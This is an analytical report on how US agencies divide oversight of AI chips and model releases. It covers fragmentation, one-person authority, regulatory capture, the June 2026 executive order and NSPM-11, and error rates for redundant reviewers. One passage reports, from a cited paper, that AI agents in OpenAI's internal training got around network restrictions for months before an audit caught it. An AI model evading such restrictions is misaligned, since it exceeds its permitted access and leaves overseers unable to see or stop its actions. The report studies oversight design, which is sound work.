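# Who oversees AI compute and deployment: scattered mandates, one-person authority and the risk of capture

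## What oversight of compute and deployment consists of, and how it goes wrong

Governments oversee advanced AI at two main points, compute and deployment. AI compute is the specialised chips, data centres and cloud services that developers use to train and run AI models. Deployment is when a developer makes a trained model available to users. Most of these oversight powers concern frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

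Governments often divide power over AI compute and deployment among several offices. An export authority may control the chips, while a testing institute examines the models and a purchasing office decides which ones the state will use. Yet a single official can sometimes decide a case almost alone. Critics therefore complain both that too many bodies are involved and that too few people make the decisions. These complaints are often mixed with a third, that the industry has captured the overseers.

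### The levers

The usual case for starting with chips comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Chips are also easier to withhold than algorithms or copied files. Officials can count chips and estimate how much calculation they perform. Very few firms design the chips, fabricate them or build the machines used to fabricate them, so a rule that binds a handful of companies reaches most of the market.

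The oldest tool for overseeing compute is the export licence, which a seller must obtain before shipping a listed item abroad. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023, using performance thresholds to decide which chips were covered. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that such rules assume officials can check who uses a chip after the sale and can spot chips that travel through third countries. The rules don't give officials the means to do either.

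Reporting duties inform a government but leave the developer free to proceed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and its developer must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 also required reports on computing clusters that had fast networking between machines and could exceed 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the EU threshold in about 28 hours. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

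Both thresholds are fixed in law, so they become outdated as training runs grow. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation used in frontier training runs has doubled about every six months, a tenfold rise in roughly twenty months. The reports also rest on figures that developers supply, and Ansari found no independent technical check on them in the EU, the United States or Britain. Cloud companies could fill part of the gap by verifying who rents large amounts of compute, as banks verify their customers, but a customer refused by one provider can split the work among others.

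Data-centre permits are a less precise form of oversight. A large site needs planning consent and a grid connection, and the authorities that grant them can refuse, delay or attach conditions. But these authorities mostly assess land, water and power use, and have little reason to know what the chips will compute.

Chip controls also have a limit that better enforcement would not remove. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that a capability which is expensive today becomes about ten times cheaper within a year or so. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports an argument that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make control through compute partly obsolete because use no longer passes through a few cloud companies. Both points are reasons to regulate deployment as well. Officials can examine what a model does at that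 stage, and Ball adds that so few firms build frontier models that monitoring them by law would not require a large new bureaucracy.

At this second point, the mildest measure is pre-release testing, in which a government body or outside evaluator examines a model before the developer releases it. Britain's AI Security Institute does this by agreement with developers and has no statutory right to insist. This arrangement avoids the problem of ageing thresholds but lasts only as long as the firms cooperate. The strongest measure is an order that stops a release or withdraws a model already in use, such as the one that took two models offline in June 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades governance capacity, has separate criteria for whether high-risk or frontier systems need approval or filing and whether an authority has begun a suspension, withdrawal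 or restriction since 2024. Separating the two seems right, because a power that nobody has used is hard to assess from the statute alone.

Exclusion from public purchasing falls somewhere in between. If a government declines to buy a firm's models, or bars its own contractors from using them, other customers can still buy them. But the exclusion can seriously harm a firm that depends on public contracts.

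Oversight measures can be sorted by whether they let a government see AI activity or stop it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) separates the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and argues that no structure at present connects the three. In the paper's main case, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The authority to stop would not have been enough on its own, because until the audit nobody knew there was anything to stop.

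### Four ways for bodies to get in each other's way

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress, gives standard definitions of three of the relevant conditions in *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015). To see how they differ, suppose a developer is about to release a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems.

Fragmentation means that more than one agency, or more than one office within an agency, is involved in the same broad area of national need and, in GAO's definition, that the service could be improved. If one agency licenses the export of the chips and another tests the model, oversight of AI security is fragmented. Agencies overlap when they have similar goals, do similar things or deal with the same people. A civilian institute and an intelligence service might both study the model's hacking skills, the institute to advise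 the developer and the intelligence service to protect government networks. Duplication occurs when two bodies carry out the same activity for the same recipients, as when both run the same test on the same model and the developer's engineers answer the same questions twice.

GAO's three terms do not cover outright conflict, although GAO instructs analysts in its guide to check whether related programmes are working at cross-purposes. Here, incoherence means that bodies of the same government give a firm conflicting requirements or decisions. In the invented case, one body orders the developer to open the model to outside researchers, and another forbids access by foreign nationals, who make up half of the research team.

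None of the first three is a fault by definition. GAO uses the terms to describe a structure, whether its effects are good or bad, and its study of consumer product safety found both. Eight US agencies shared oversight of that field in 2014. Some infant carriers can also serve as car seats, so the road safety agency and the consumer product agency both regulated them, and agencies told GAO that this mix of expertise made oversight more comprehensive. But for some recreational boating equipment, it was unclear whether the Coast Guard or the consumer product agency was responsible. The two seldom dealt with each other, and only informally, and GAO warned that unsafe products might go unregulated as a result. The difference between the two cases was whether anyone had settled which agency was responsible for what.

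### Capture

Capture is a different kind of failure, because it can happen even when agencies' responsibilities are clearly divided. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the classic statement of the idea, Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly the industry's benefit. He reasoned that firms want to use the state's power to coerce to get subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Barriers are often worth more to them than subsidies, which attract new firms that claim a share. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

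He also tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farms owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where trucks threatened the railways less because the average railway haul was long. Across 48 states, these three variables accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

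That result is weaker than it looks, because a rule that suits an industry is not proof of capture. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relay the innocent explanation that thinly populated states have long railway hauls and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about the public might have set the same limits. They also note that the deregulation of airlines and trucking, which followed within about a decade, fits badly with the theory that industries obtain regulation to keep rivals out.

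Carleton University's *Regulatory Capture* reproduces a stricter definition by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss. Regulation is captured if it consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry's own intent or action is the cause. This report uses that definition and includes cases where a single firm causes the shift.

Industries can capture a regulator in several ways. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the theory and evidence, covers models of revolving doors (officials who move between an agency and the firms it oversees), lobbying through information, and coercive pressure. A simpler division, based on *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014), is into money, information and shared outlook.

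Firms can capture a regulator through money without paying bribes. The agency may depend on them for its budget, or its staff may hope for better-paid jobs with them. Kwak identifies the Office of Thrift Supervision as the worst offender. This US banking regulator got part of its funding from fees paid by the institutions it supervised, and it seemed to court them with the promise of lax supervision.

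Capture through information can happen without any such temptation. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner on how interest groups overwhelm an agency with complex submissions that it must by law consider. An honest agency can also end up relying on firms' data because it cannot examine them sceptically. An AI regulator that works from self-reported compute figures is in a similar position.

Shared outlook is the hardest of the three to identify. Officials come to see the world as the industry does, and sincerely believe that what is good for the industry is good for the country. ProMarket, summarising Kwak, describes one mechanism as group identification, in which regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they see as part of their own group. Kwak concedes that this is difficult to prove. There were respectable arguments for financial deregulation before the 2007–2008 crisis,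 and a bad outcome does not show that a decision was corrupt or even unreasonable when officials made it.

Capture also comes in degrees, as Moss and Carpenter argue in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. Kwak calls it strong when the regulation harms the public, and weak when the regulation only delivers less benefit than it should. Weak capture is a reason to repair an oversight body, while strong capture may be a reason to abolish it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would rather not create the body at all. He expects rules written specially for AI to favour the largest technology companies, and prefers the general law of contract, fraud and liability for harm. His worry applies most to a costly licence to develop models, which is the kind of barrier to entry Stigler described. It applies less to a refusal to let a chipmaker export, which costs the chipmaker sales. Liability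 also mostly applies after the harm has happened, so it does little about a model that should not have been released.

### How many bodies, and how many people

Concentrated personal authority means that one official or adviser can in practice decide a case without needing others' agreement, being bound by published criteria or facing prompt review. It is not a form of capture, because an official who is honest, or hostile to the industry, can still decide alone.

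Oversight can be fragmented and still leave decisions to one person. One body or several may hold a power, and using it may require one person's decision or the agreement of several, which gives four combinations.

| | One person can decide | Several people must agree |
|---|---|---|
| One body holds the power | An agency head stops a release on their own signature | The members of a commission vote on the release |
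| Several bodies hold the power | Agencies dispute the case, and one adviser to the head of government settles it | Several departments must all approve a chip licence |

Scattered mandates can still leave one person deciding. People tend to overlook this case, the lower-left cell, because many agencies look like many checks. Suppose that two departments each have a plausible claim to decide whether a model may be released, and no statute ranks them. Neither can overrule the other, so the dispute goes to the head of government, who has little time for it and relies on whichever adviser is in the room. That adviser now decides, perhaps with no formal mandate, and neither department has to defend the result. I am inferring this from how hierarchies work, not from data, and GAO's boating case shows that unclear mandates can also end with nobody acting. My guess is that nobody acts on the quiet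 cases and the contested ones go to the adviser.

One person can act within hours, while formal review can be slow and expensive. Stigler cites a finding that gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 per cent more than gas sold within a state because of the administrative costs and delays of federal review. It is also easier to hold one person responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every consequential decision to have an identifiable owner because committees diffuse responsibility. They also want someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the outcome to challenge the decision beforehand, and a record of what became of the challenge.

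Having several decision-makers brings more varied expertise and a better chance of catching errors. Separate bodies can also compete, as they would under Ball's proposal that government authorise multiple private overseers and let developers opt in to them. He includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and the record of the Office of Thrift Supervision suggests they would need to be strong.

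Requiring several decision-makers to agree can restrain the industry or protect it, depending on what happens when they disagree. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the example of a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the rocket. A chip licence that needs approval from three departments works the same way, so an exporter has to persuade all three. But if a model can be released unless three departments agree to stop it, the developer needs to persuade only one.

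## Mapping who holds which power

Anyone who wants to merge, separate or restrain oversight bodies first has to know what each of them can do. GAO's guide describes a procedure for finding out, in which analysts identify fragmented, overlapping or duplicate programmes, list the likely effects, check those effects against evaluations, and only then propose changes. GAO wrote the guide for federal programmes such as food aid and housing support. The procedure has to change slightly for oversight powers, because one office often tests a model while another decides what happens to it. The version adapted for AI has five steps.

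1. **List the powers.** GAO lets analysts start from goals, from the people served, from the services, from the agencies or from the budget. For AI it is easiest to start from what officials can do to a developer or a chipmaker, such as refuse an export, test a model, stop a release or end a contract.
2. **Record four roles for each power:** who tests, who recommends, who decides and who hears appeals. This is the main adaptation. GAO's own form records the administering agency and how it operates.
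3. **Note the legal basis, the staff and the money.** GAO also suggests noting which congressional committee is in charge. The legal basis matters because a president can revoke an executive order in a day, while only Congress can repeal a statute.
4. **Mark gaps, overlaps and conflicts.** Where the law leaves the authority of two regulators unclear, GAO advises reading outside reports or surveying the officials who run the programmes.
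5. **Judge the effects, good and bad.** Among GAO's questions are whether anyone intended the overlap, whether each body knows its role, and whether the arrangement is worth its cost.

Mapping who holds which power starts with deciding what to count, and that decision can change the result. In 2012 GAO counted 209 federal programmes for science and mathematics education at 13 agencies. The next year, an administration committee counted 252 at 11 agencies. The committee included only activities with their own budget of at least $300,000, while GAO used other criteria and an earlier budget year. Neither count was wrong, but a reader who compared them without knowing these differences would think the government had added 43 programmes in a year.

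GAO recommends a diagram for the fourth step. In its study of consumer product safety, it sent the eight agencies a questionnaire about how they worked together. It then drew lines between the agencies that cooperated, with thicker lines for pairs that cooperated in more ways, such as through written agreements or working groups. A thin or missing line between two bodies that cover the same subject is a good reason to check for problems.

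The fifth step can produce a mixed answer. GAO's review of 18 food aid programmes found that having a variety of programmes helped households, since no single one was meant to cover all their needs. But it also found that local offices spent staff time running similar programmes separately, and that little was known about the effectiveness of 11 of the 18.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identified 94 government-wide AI requirements in force in July 2025, and ten groups with an oversight or advisory role. Most of the duties it summarises concern the government's own use of AI, such as requirements that agencies list their AI systems, appoint a chief AI officer and follow rules on buying models. These duties give officials little power over companies that train models or sell chips, so the figures are easy to misuse as a measure of how closely the government oversees those companies.

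### The two documents of June 2026

Most of the recent assignments come from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that he signed three days later.

The order, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The NSA is the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and CISA defends civilian federal networks. The three had to consult the president's science adviser, the National Cyber Director (who advises the president on cybersecurity) and the Commerce Department through its standards institute, NIST. The order does not name CAISI, the unit within NIST that tests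 frontier models under voluntary agreements.

A model that reaches a threshold on the test becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting others, but the wording is ambiguous. Grammatically, it means that the director sets the threshold, which someone else could then apply. Horizon, an organisation that places specialists in federal offices, interprets it in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* to mean that the director decides about each model. Either way, one official has the final say, and the order contains no published criteria and no appeal.

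The same three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the trusted partners who get the model early. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Law firms read it the same way. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a voluntary framework, and McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes voluntary sharing.

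Other summaries are less reliable. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* wrongly classifies the order as a "testing requirement". Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes access up to 30 days before public release, but the order sets the period at up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners, which may come well before public release. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, credits the NSA alone with setting up the voluntary mechanism, although the Treasury and CISA share that task.

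Section 3(c) is also narrower than it looks. It provides only that this section of the order creates no licensing power. Another clause preserves all the authority agencies hold by statute, so the order did not stop Commerce from using export-control law on a model later in June.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers AI used by the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It gives the Secretary of War (the Pentagon's head), the Director of National Intelligence and some other agency heads strong power over purchasing, and requires them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off or degrade a system that the armed forces depend on. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year,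 but must report each one personally and in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

The memorandum also directs the NSA and the intelligence director to write standard methods for testing AI in national security systems. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director review these methods before publication. The Energy Department helps plan secure computing facilities and, with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, forms security partnerships with AI companies. The memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Department and gives it no task.

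### The federal map in December 2026

The table applies the first two steps, and the legal basis from the third, to nine federal bodies. The assignments come from the order and the memorandum where possible. Neither document mentions BIS, which administers export controls, or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business practices, so their entries are based on the general law.

| Body | Power and its basis | Tests or recommends | Decides | Appeal |
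|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Export licences for chips, and in June 2026 a restriction on a model; export-control law | Other departments review licence applications | Commerce | Inside Commerce |
| CAISI | Pre-release testing; voluntary agreements | Tests models for cyber and biological risks, among others | Nothing binding | Does not arise |
| NSA | Designation of covered frontier models; the order | Builds the classified test with the Treasury and CISA | NSA director | None in the order |
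| CISA | Defence of civilian federal networks; statute and the order | Helps build the test; advises the NSA director | Directives that bind agencies, not developers | None in the order |
| Treasury | Clearinghouse for software flaws; the order | Helps build the test and the framework | How to organise the clearinghouse | None in the order |
| National Cyber Director | Consultation and review; both documents | Advises the NSA director; reviews testing methods | Nothing formally | Does not arise |
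| Energy | Laboratories and secure computing; statute and the memorandum | Has facilities for classified testing | Nothing about private releases | Does not arise |
| Pentagon | Contracts with AI companies; purchasing law and the memorandum | Helps write testing methods, through the NSA | Secretary, for military systems | Courts, under other law |
| FTC | Action against unfair or deceptive practices; statute | Investigates companies | Commissioners, by vote | Federal courts |

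The third step ends with staff and money, which do not match the tasks. The National Cyber Director has a say at nearly every stage of the order, but Horizon estimated in June that the office had a few dozen people. CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The Treasury had done little on AI policy six months earlier, and Horizon could not establish which Treasury office would lead the new work. The NSA, by contrast, has one of the government's largest groups of technical cyber specialists.

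CAISI has about 30 people and less than $15 million a year, according to Gold in *'It feels like early COVID'*, a late-summer CNN report. Chris Fall was its director when Commerce announced new testing agreements in May, but by the end of August a member of Congress was asking the Commerce Secretary why it had no permanent director.

A second executive order, on 29 September, led to a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, who had no role in the June order. On 13 October, the Attorney General set up a related task force inside the Justice Department. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, it sorts out overlapping investigations among prosecutors. It also took over the staff and open cases of a task force that the department had announced in January, so it replaced an existing body. The new task force is a coordinator, since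 its cases concern criminal misuse and civil enforcement, and it has no say over whether a developer may release a model.

### Gaps, overlaps and conflicts

The biggest gap is in the "Decides" column, where no official can require a developer to submit a model for testing before release. Commerce can restrict a model's export without any test result from CAISI or the NSA, and this may in practice force the developer to withdraw the model.

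A second gap is that the order's test covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI also evaluates biological risks, and the Energy Department's weapons laboratories have deep expertise in them, but nobody has the job of designating a model because of its biological capabilities. The current arrangement grew out of one event, Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws to release publicly. Horizon expects different offices to lead if the next alarm is about biology.

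The two June documents also give no office a view of private training runs inside the United States. BIS monitors chip exports, and the memorandum's computing plan covers machines for the government's own use.

Mandates overlap most in the testing of cyber capabilities. The developer of a strong model could let CAISI test it under their agreement, submit it for the order's classified test, and take part in the attack exercises that the memorandum encourages between companies and security agencies. The memorandum tells agencies to coordinate their dealings with industry, but only "when practicable", and the instruction does not apply to Commerce.

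This overlap is duplication only if the bodies measure the same things. The NSA can test against classified information, which a civilian unit may not hold. But Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The order's test is classified, so outsiders can't compare it with CAISI's work.

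The clearest conflict is over Anthropic, which one part of the government treated as a security risk while others relied on it for security work. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk because it would not lift limits on military use of its models. The designation all but barred Anthropic from federal contracts, but according to Klare, many federal agencies kept using its Claude models. Gold adds that Anthropic worked closely with the White House even while it fought the designation in court. By the end of August, a federal court had ordered the designation removed, but a related case was still pending.

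### What the formal map missed in May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI appeared to be at the centre of model testing. The Commerce Department had assigned it to develop and conduct evaluations in coordination with the Pentagon, the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and the intelligence agencies. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that day Commerce announced new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI would be able to evaluate models both before and after their release.

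The announcement disappeared within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the page showed an error message on 11 May and later redirected to CAISI's general site. Gold's sources say the White House asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with the executive order it was preparing. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that CAISI's staff never learned the reason.

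CAISI also received instructions to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings, although its written mandate included coordinating with other agencies. On a diagram like GAO's, the lines between CAISI and the security agencies would have thinned or disappeared that month, though none of the formal entries would have changed.

A dispute over who should evaluate models lay behind the deletion. The Next Web describes three camps. The National Cyber Director's office proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Its allies among national security officials argued that a model able to find and exploit software flaws on its own was a matter for the intelligence agencies. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing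 as a weapon. The third camp, aides close to the industry, thought any regulation would slow American companies.

Commerce's objection is serious because every US arrangement for testing models before release depends on the developer's consent. If developers avoided a centre, it would have no models to test, however skilled its staff. The security officials also had a point, because a civilian unit may not know which flaws foreign intelligence services are already exploiting and may therefore misjudge how dangerous a model is.

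Trump called off a first signing on 21 May, and the June order gave neither side what it wanted. It gave the decision to the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency inside the Pentagon, rather than to a new centre under the intelligence director. Commerce kept a right to be consulted. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the order was seen as a win for the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director.

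Accounts differ on how close CAISI came to a formal role. The Next Web reports that the draft order would have given CAISI a mandate. But the signed order does not mention CAISI, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. Either The Next Web describes an earlier draft or it is mistaken.

Much of this story comes from unnamed officials, who may have been fighting for their own departments. But the deleted page and the text of the order don't depend on their accounts, and together they show that White House officials could sideline a Commerce unit without changing its mandate. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, seems to have drawn the same conclusion. After reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its findings, he asked for an explanation in a letter of 30 June, published by Senator Budd's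 office (2026). He addressed it to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, although CAISI belongs to neither of them.

A useful map therefore needs two more columns, one for who can halt a body's work in practice and one for when the body last used its power. The second column also helps identify duties that were assigned but never carried out. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on carrying out federal AI requirements. By July 2025, the agencies had implemented four.

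These columns are harder to fill in than the others. GAO ends each stage of analysis by confirming the findings with the agencies concerned. But officials at the White House budget office and science office declined to meet its auditors for the 2025 count, though the science office sent written comments. When Axios asked in June why CAISI had no role in the order, a Commerce spokesperson declined to answer. An outside analyst may have to work from deleted pages, court filings and letters from Congress.

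### Does the technology need this many bodies?

Administration officials defend the spread of powers, telling Gold that involving several departments is right for a technology that touches so many industries. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told Axios that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Some in Washington add that a fixed regime could soon be out of date.

This is persuasive in some areas. The Treasury knows the banks, CISA knows the networks of hospitals and utilities, and the Energy Department's laboratories have expertise in nuclear and biological weapons that a new AI agency would take years to build. The argument about flexibility also has some force, because an agency designed around the cyber scare of April 2026 might be badly equipped for a biological one.

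The defence is weaker for the testing of cyber capabilities, where several bodies examine the same models for the same danger. GAO asks whether anyone planned the overlap and whether the roles are clear. Someone may have planned it, since the order's drafters knew what CAISI did, but the roles were not clear. After the August deadline for the framework had passed, people familiar with the matter told Gold that AI companies were still confused about which types of model the government would review. Officials were also still arguing over whether to route testing through the NSA. Those against it said that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would get in the way. The two bodies already work together on evaluations, so the disagreement is more about which of them answers to the other than about whether both should exist.

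Reorganising the agencies would not settle that by itself. GAO's guide describes a close parallel in the State Department's arms control bureaus. The department reorganised them partly to remove overlap, but GAO found in 2009 that the overlap remained. Some employees said that certain offices had too much work and others too little. One cause was that the department's manual did not make clear which bureau did what, and the department wrote the roles down in 2011. Neither of the June documents contains the equivalent for AI, which would be a rule on who makes the decision when CAISI considers a model dangerous but the NSA's test puts it below the threshold.

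## Deciding when two bodies should check the same thing

CAISI and the NSA need a rule for settling disagreements only if both of them should be testing the same models. Giving the work to one of them would avoid what GAO calls duplication, which is several bodies doing the same thing to the same firms. Duplication is sometimes wasteful, but a second reviewer can also catch what the first one misses. Whoever designs the oversight can estimate beforehand whether that benefit justifies the extra work.

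The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He opens with an airliner that landed safely with a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau thought that parts that normally look superfluous make public administration reliable, just as they did the plane. Managers who strip an organisation down to its essential parts assume they know which parts are essential, and often they don't. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that in an organisation with only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected".

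If a government has only one testing body, that body's mistakes can stay hidden until a model does harm, because nobody else has checked the model.

### What a second reviewer changes

Suppose a reviewer misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10 per cent of safe ones. The government adds a second reviewer with the same error rates, who gathers separate evidence, so their mistakes are independent. With these invented figures, the pair's combined error rates depend heavily on the voting rule.

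If either reviewer can stop a release, a dangerous model gets through only when both miss it, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of cases. Both clear a safe model in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of cases, so they wrongly stop 19 per cent. If both must agree to stop a release, they stop a dangerous model in only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of cases. This rule protects the public less well than a single reviewer would, because it lets through 36 per cent of dangerous models instead of 20 per cent, though it wrongly stops only 1 per cent of safe ones.

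All of this assumes that the two reviewers use separate evidence. If both rely on the same tests supplied by the developer, and read them the same way, they make the same mistakes, and the second reviewer only adds expense. Real cases probably fall between fully separate and fully shared evidence. The table includes a case in which the reviewers share their evidence, and therefore their verdict, for half of the models and work separately on the rest.

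| Arrangement | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Two with separate evidence; either can stop a release | 4% | 19% |
| Two with separate evidence; both must agree to stop it | 36% | 1% |
| Two sharing evidence half the time; either can stop a release | 12% | 14.5% |
| Two sharing evidence half the time; both must agree to stop it | 28% | 5.5% |
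| Two always sharing evidence; either rule | 20% | 10% |
| Two with separate evidence; a third decides when they disagree | 10.4% | 2.8% |

The value of a second veto also depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose developers submit 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and a single reviewer lets 2 dangerous models through and stops 9 safe ones. Adding a second reviewer who can also stop a release cuts the expected number of dangerous models let through to 0.4, but raises the number of safe models stopped to about 17. That is about five additional wrongful stops for each additional dangerous model caught. If only 1 model in 100 is dangerous, the same error rates give about 56 additional wrongful stops for each one caught.

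The extra veto therefore makes sense in the first case if a missed danger does more than about five times as much harm as a wrongful stop, and in the second if it does more than 56 times as much. In general, with a share *p* of dangerous models, the ratio of harms has to exceed 0.09(1 − *p*) / 0.16*p*, before counting the reviewer's own budget. A wrongful stop might mean a few weeks' delay, so a ratio of 56 is plausible for a model that could help attackers shut down hospitals, but much less plausible for one whose worst fault is bad legal advice.

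If two reviewers rely on the same evidence half the time, the second adds half as many catches and half as many wrongful stops as it would if they shared none, so the ratio of catches to wrongful stops stays the same. But the second reviewer costs just as much to run, so the more evidence the two share, the harder that cost is to justify.

The last row of the table shows a way to reduce both kinds of error. The two reviewers send their disagreements to a third, who has the same error rates and gathers evidence separately. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous, the third reviewer would examine only about 19 of the 100. Each disputed release has to wait for that review, though. This arrangement also misses more than twice as many dangerous models as two separate vetoes do, so a government that fears a catastrophe may still prefer the vetoes.

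### How officials react to a second body

The arithmetic holds the reviewers' error rates fixed, but officials may work less hard when they know someone else is checking too. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models this formally. A political principal, such as a legislature, chooses how many agencies will handle a task, and the agencies, whose aims may be opposed to the principal's, choose their own policies or effort. Redundancy can help a principal whose agencies don't share its aims. It helps less if even one agency wants roughly what the principal wants, and several agencies can then do worse than one because each leaves the work to the others.

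In the invented example, suppose that each of two reviewers with a veto becomes careless and misses 45 per cent of dangerous models instead of 20. Together they miss 0.45 × 0.45, or just over 20 per cent, so the government is paying for two reviewers and getting slightly less protection than one careful reviewer would provide. Ting's model implies that two bodies that both care about safety may be more likely to rely on each other than two with different loyalties. Making each body record its verdict before it sees the other's would partly address this, because lapses would be visible.

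Dividing the work may also make officials harder to corrupt. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) model a firm with characteristics that outsiders cannot fully observe. The regulators who monitor the firm can learn some of this information, but they are not benevolent and may offer the firm a side deal. To prevent such deals, the government has to make honesty at least as rewarding as collusion. Laffont and Martimort show that splitting the tasks and the monitoring among several regulators can make this easier and leave society better off, because each regulator has less discretion to abuse.

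In another invented case, a release is worth $100 million to a developer whose model has a dangerous cyber capability and may also have a dangerous biological one. An official who tests for both knows both results and can demand up to $100 million for silence. If different officials run the two tests, the cyber official doesn't know whether the other test has found anything. Silence about the cyber result is worth the full $100 million if the other test found nothing, but perhaps only $40 million if it found something, because the developer may then lose the release anyway. To be sure the developer will accept, the cyber official can ask for only $40 million. A smaller reward, or a smaller risk of punishment, is then enough to get that official to report the result.

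The original paper has the same condition about acceptance. Laffont and Martimort find that their result survives changes to the timing and to the firm's preferences, provided that regulators stick to "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its characteristics. The proof doesn't cover a regulator who risks refusal by asking for a higher price. The benefit would presumably also shrink if the regulators pooled what they knew, since they could then bargain as one. Sharing all test results between agencies therefore has a drawback, even though it would spare developers from answering the same questions twice.

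In a related paper, *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) models governments that may go back on their commitments. In the model, having two regulators makes those commitments harder to renegotiate, but it lowers efficiency and reduces the extra profit that a firm makes from its private information. For AI, that might mean a developer who had accepted conditions on a release could not remove them by persuading one office.

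Legislatures can also create overlaps deliberately to control agencies. The legal scholars Freeman and Rossi (2012) review this idea, and a Jotwell discussion of their article mentions game-theoretic models of what Congress may gain from overlapping or redundant jurisdictions. Congress cannot watch every office closely, so one possible gain is that an agency has more reason to act if a rival can act in its place.

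How much pressure the rival exerts depends on the wording of the statute. In *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, an article on the US financial reform of 2010, Gersen (2014) discusses two kinds of shared jurisdiction, which he calls "either-or enforcement", where either agency can act, and "mother-may-I", where one agency has to go through the other first. When one agency is captured or inactive, the other can still step in under an either-or rule. But if it has to ask permission, the inactive agency can block it by doing nothing, unless the law sets a deadline after which silence counts as consent.

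### Banks with two examiners

US banking offers a rare chance to compare two supervisors who apply the same rules to the same firms. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014) studied state-chartered banks, which have both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). After a 1994 law, the two generally alternated examinations, which took place every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Each examination ended in a rating from 1 (few concerns) to 5. Because the calendar decided which supervisor came next, regardless of the bank's condition, differences between their ratings of the same bank reflect the supervisors themselves.

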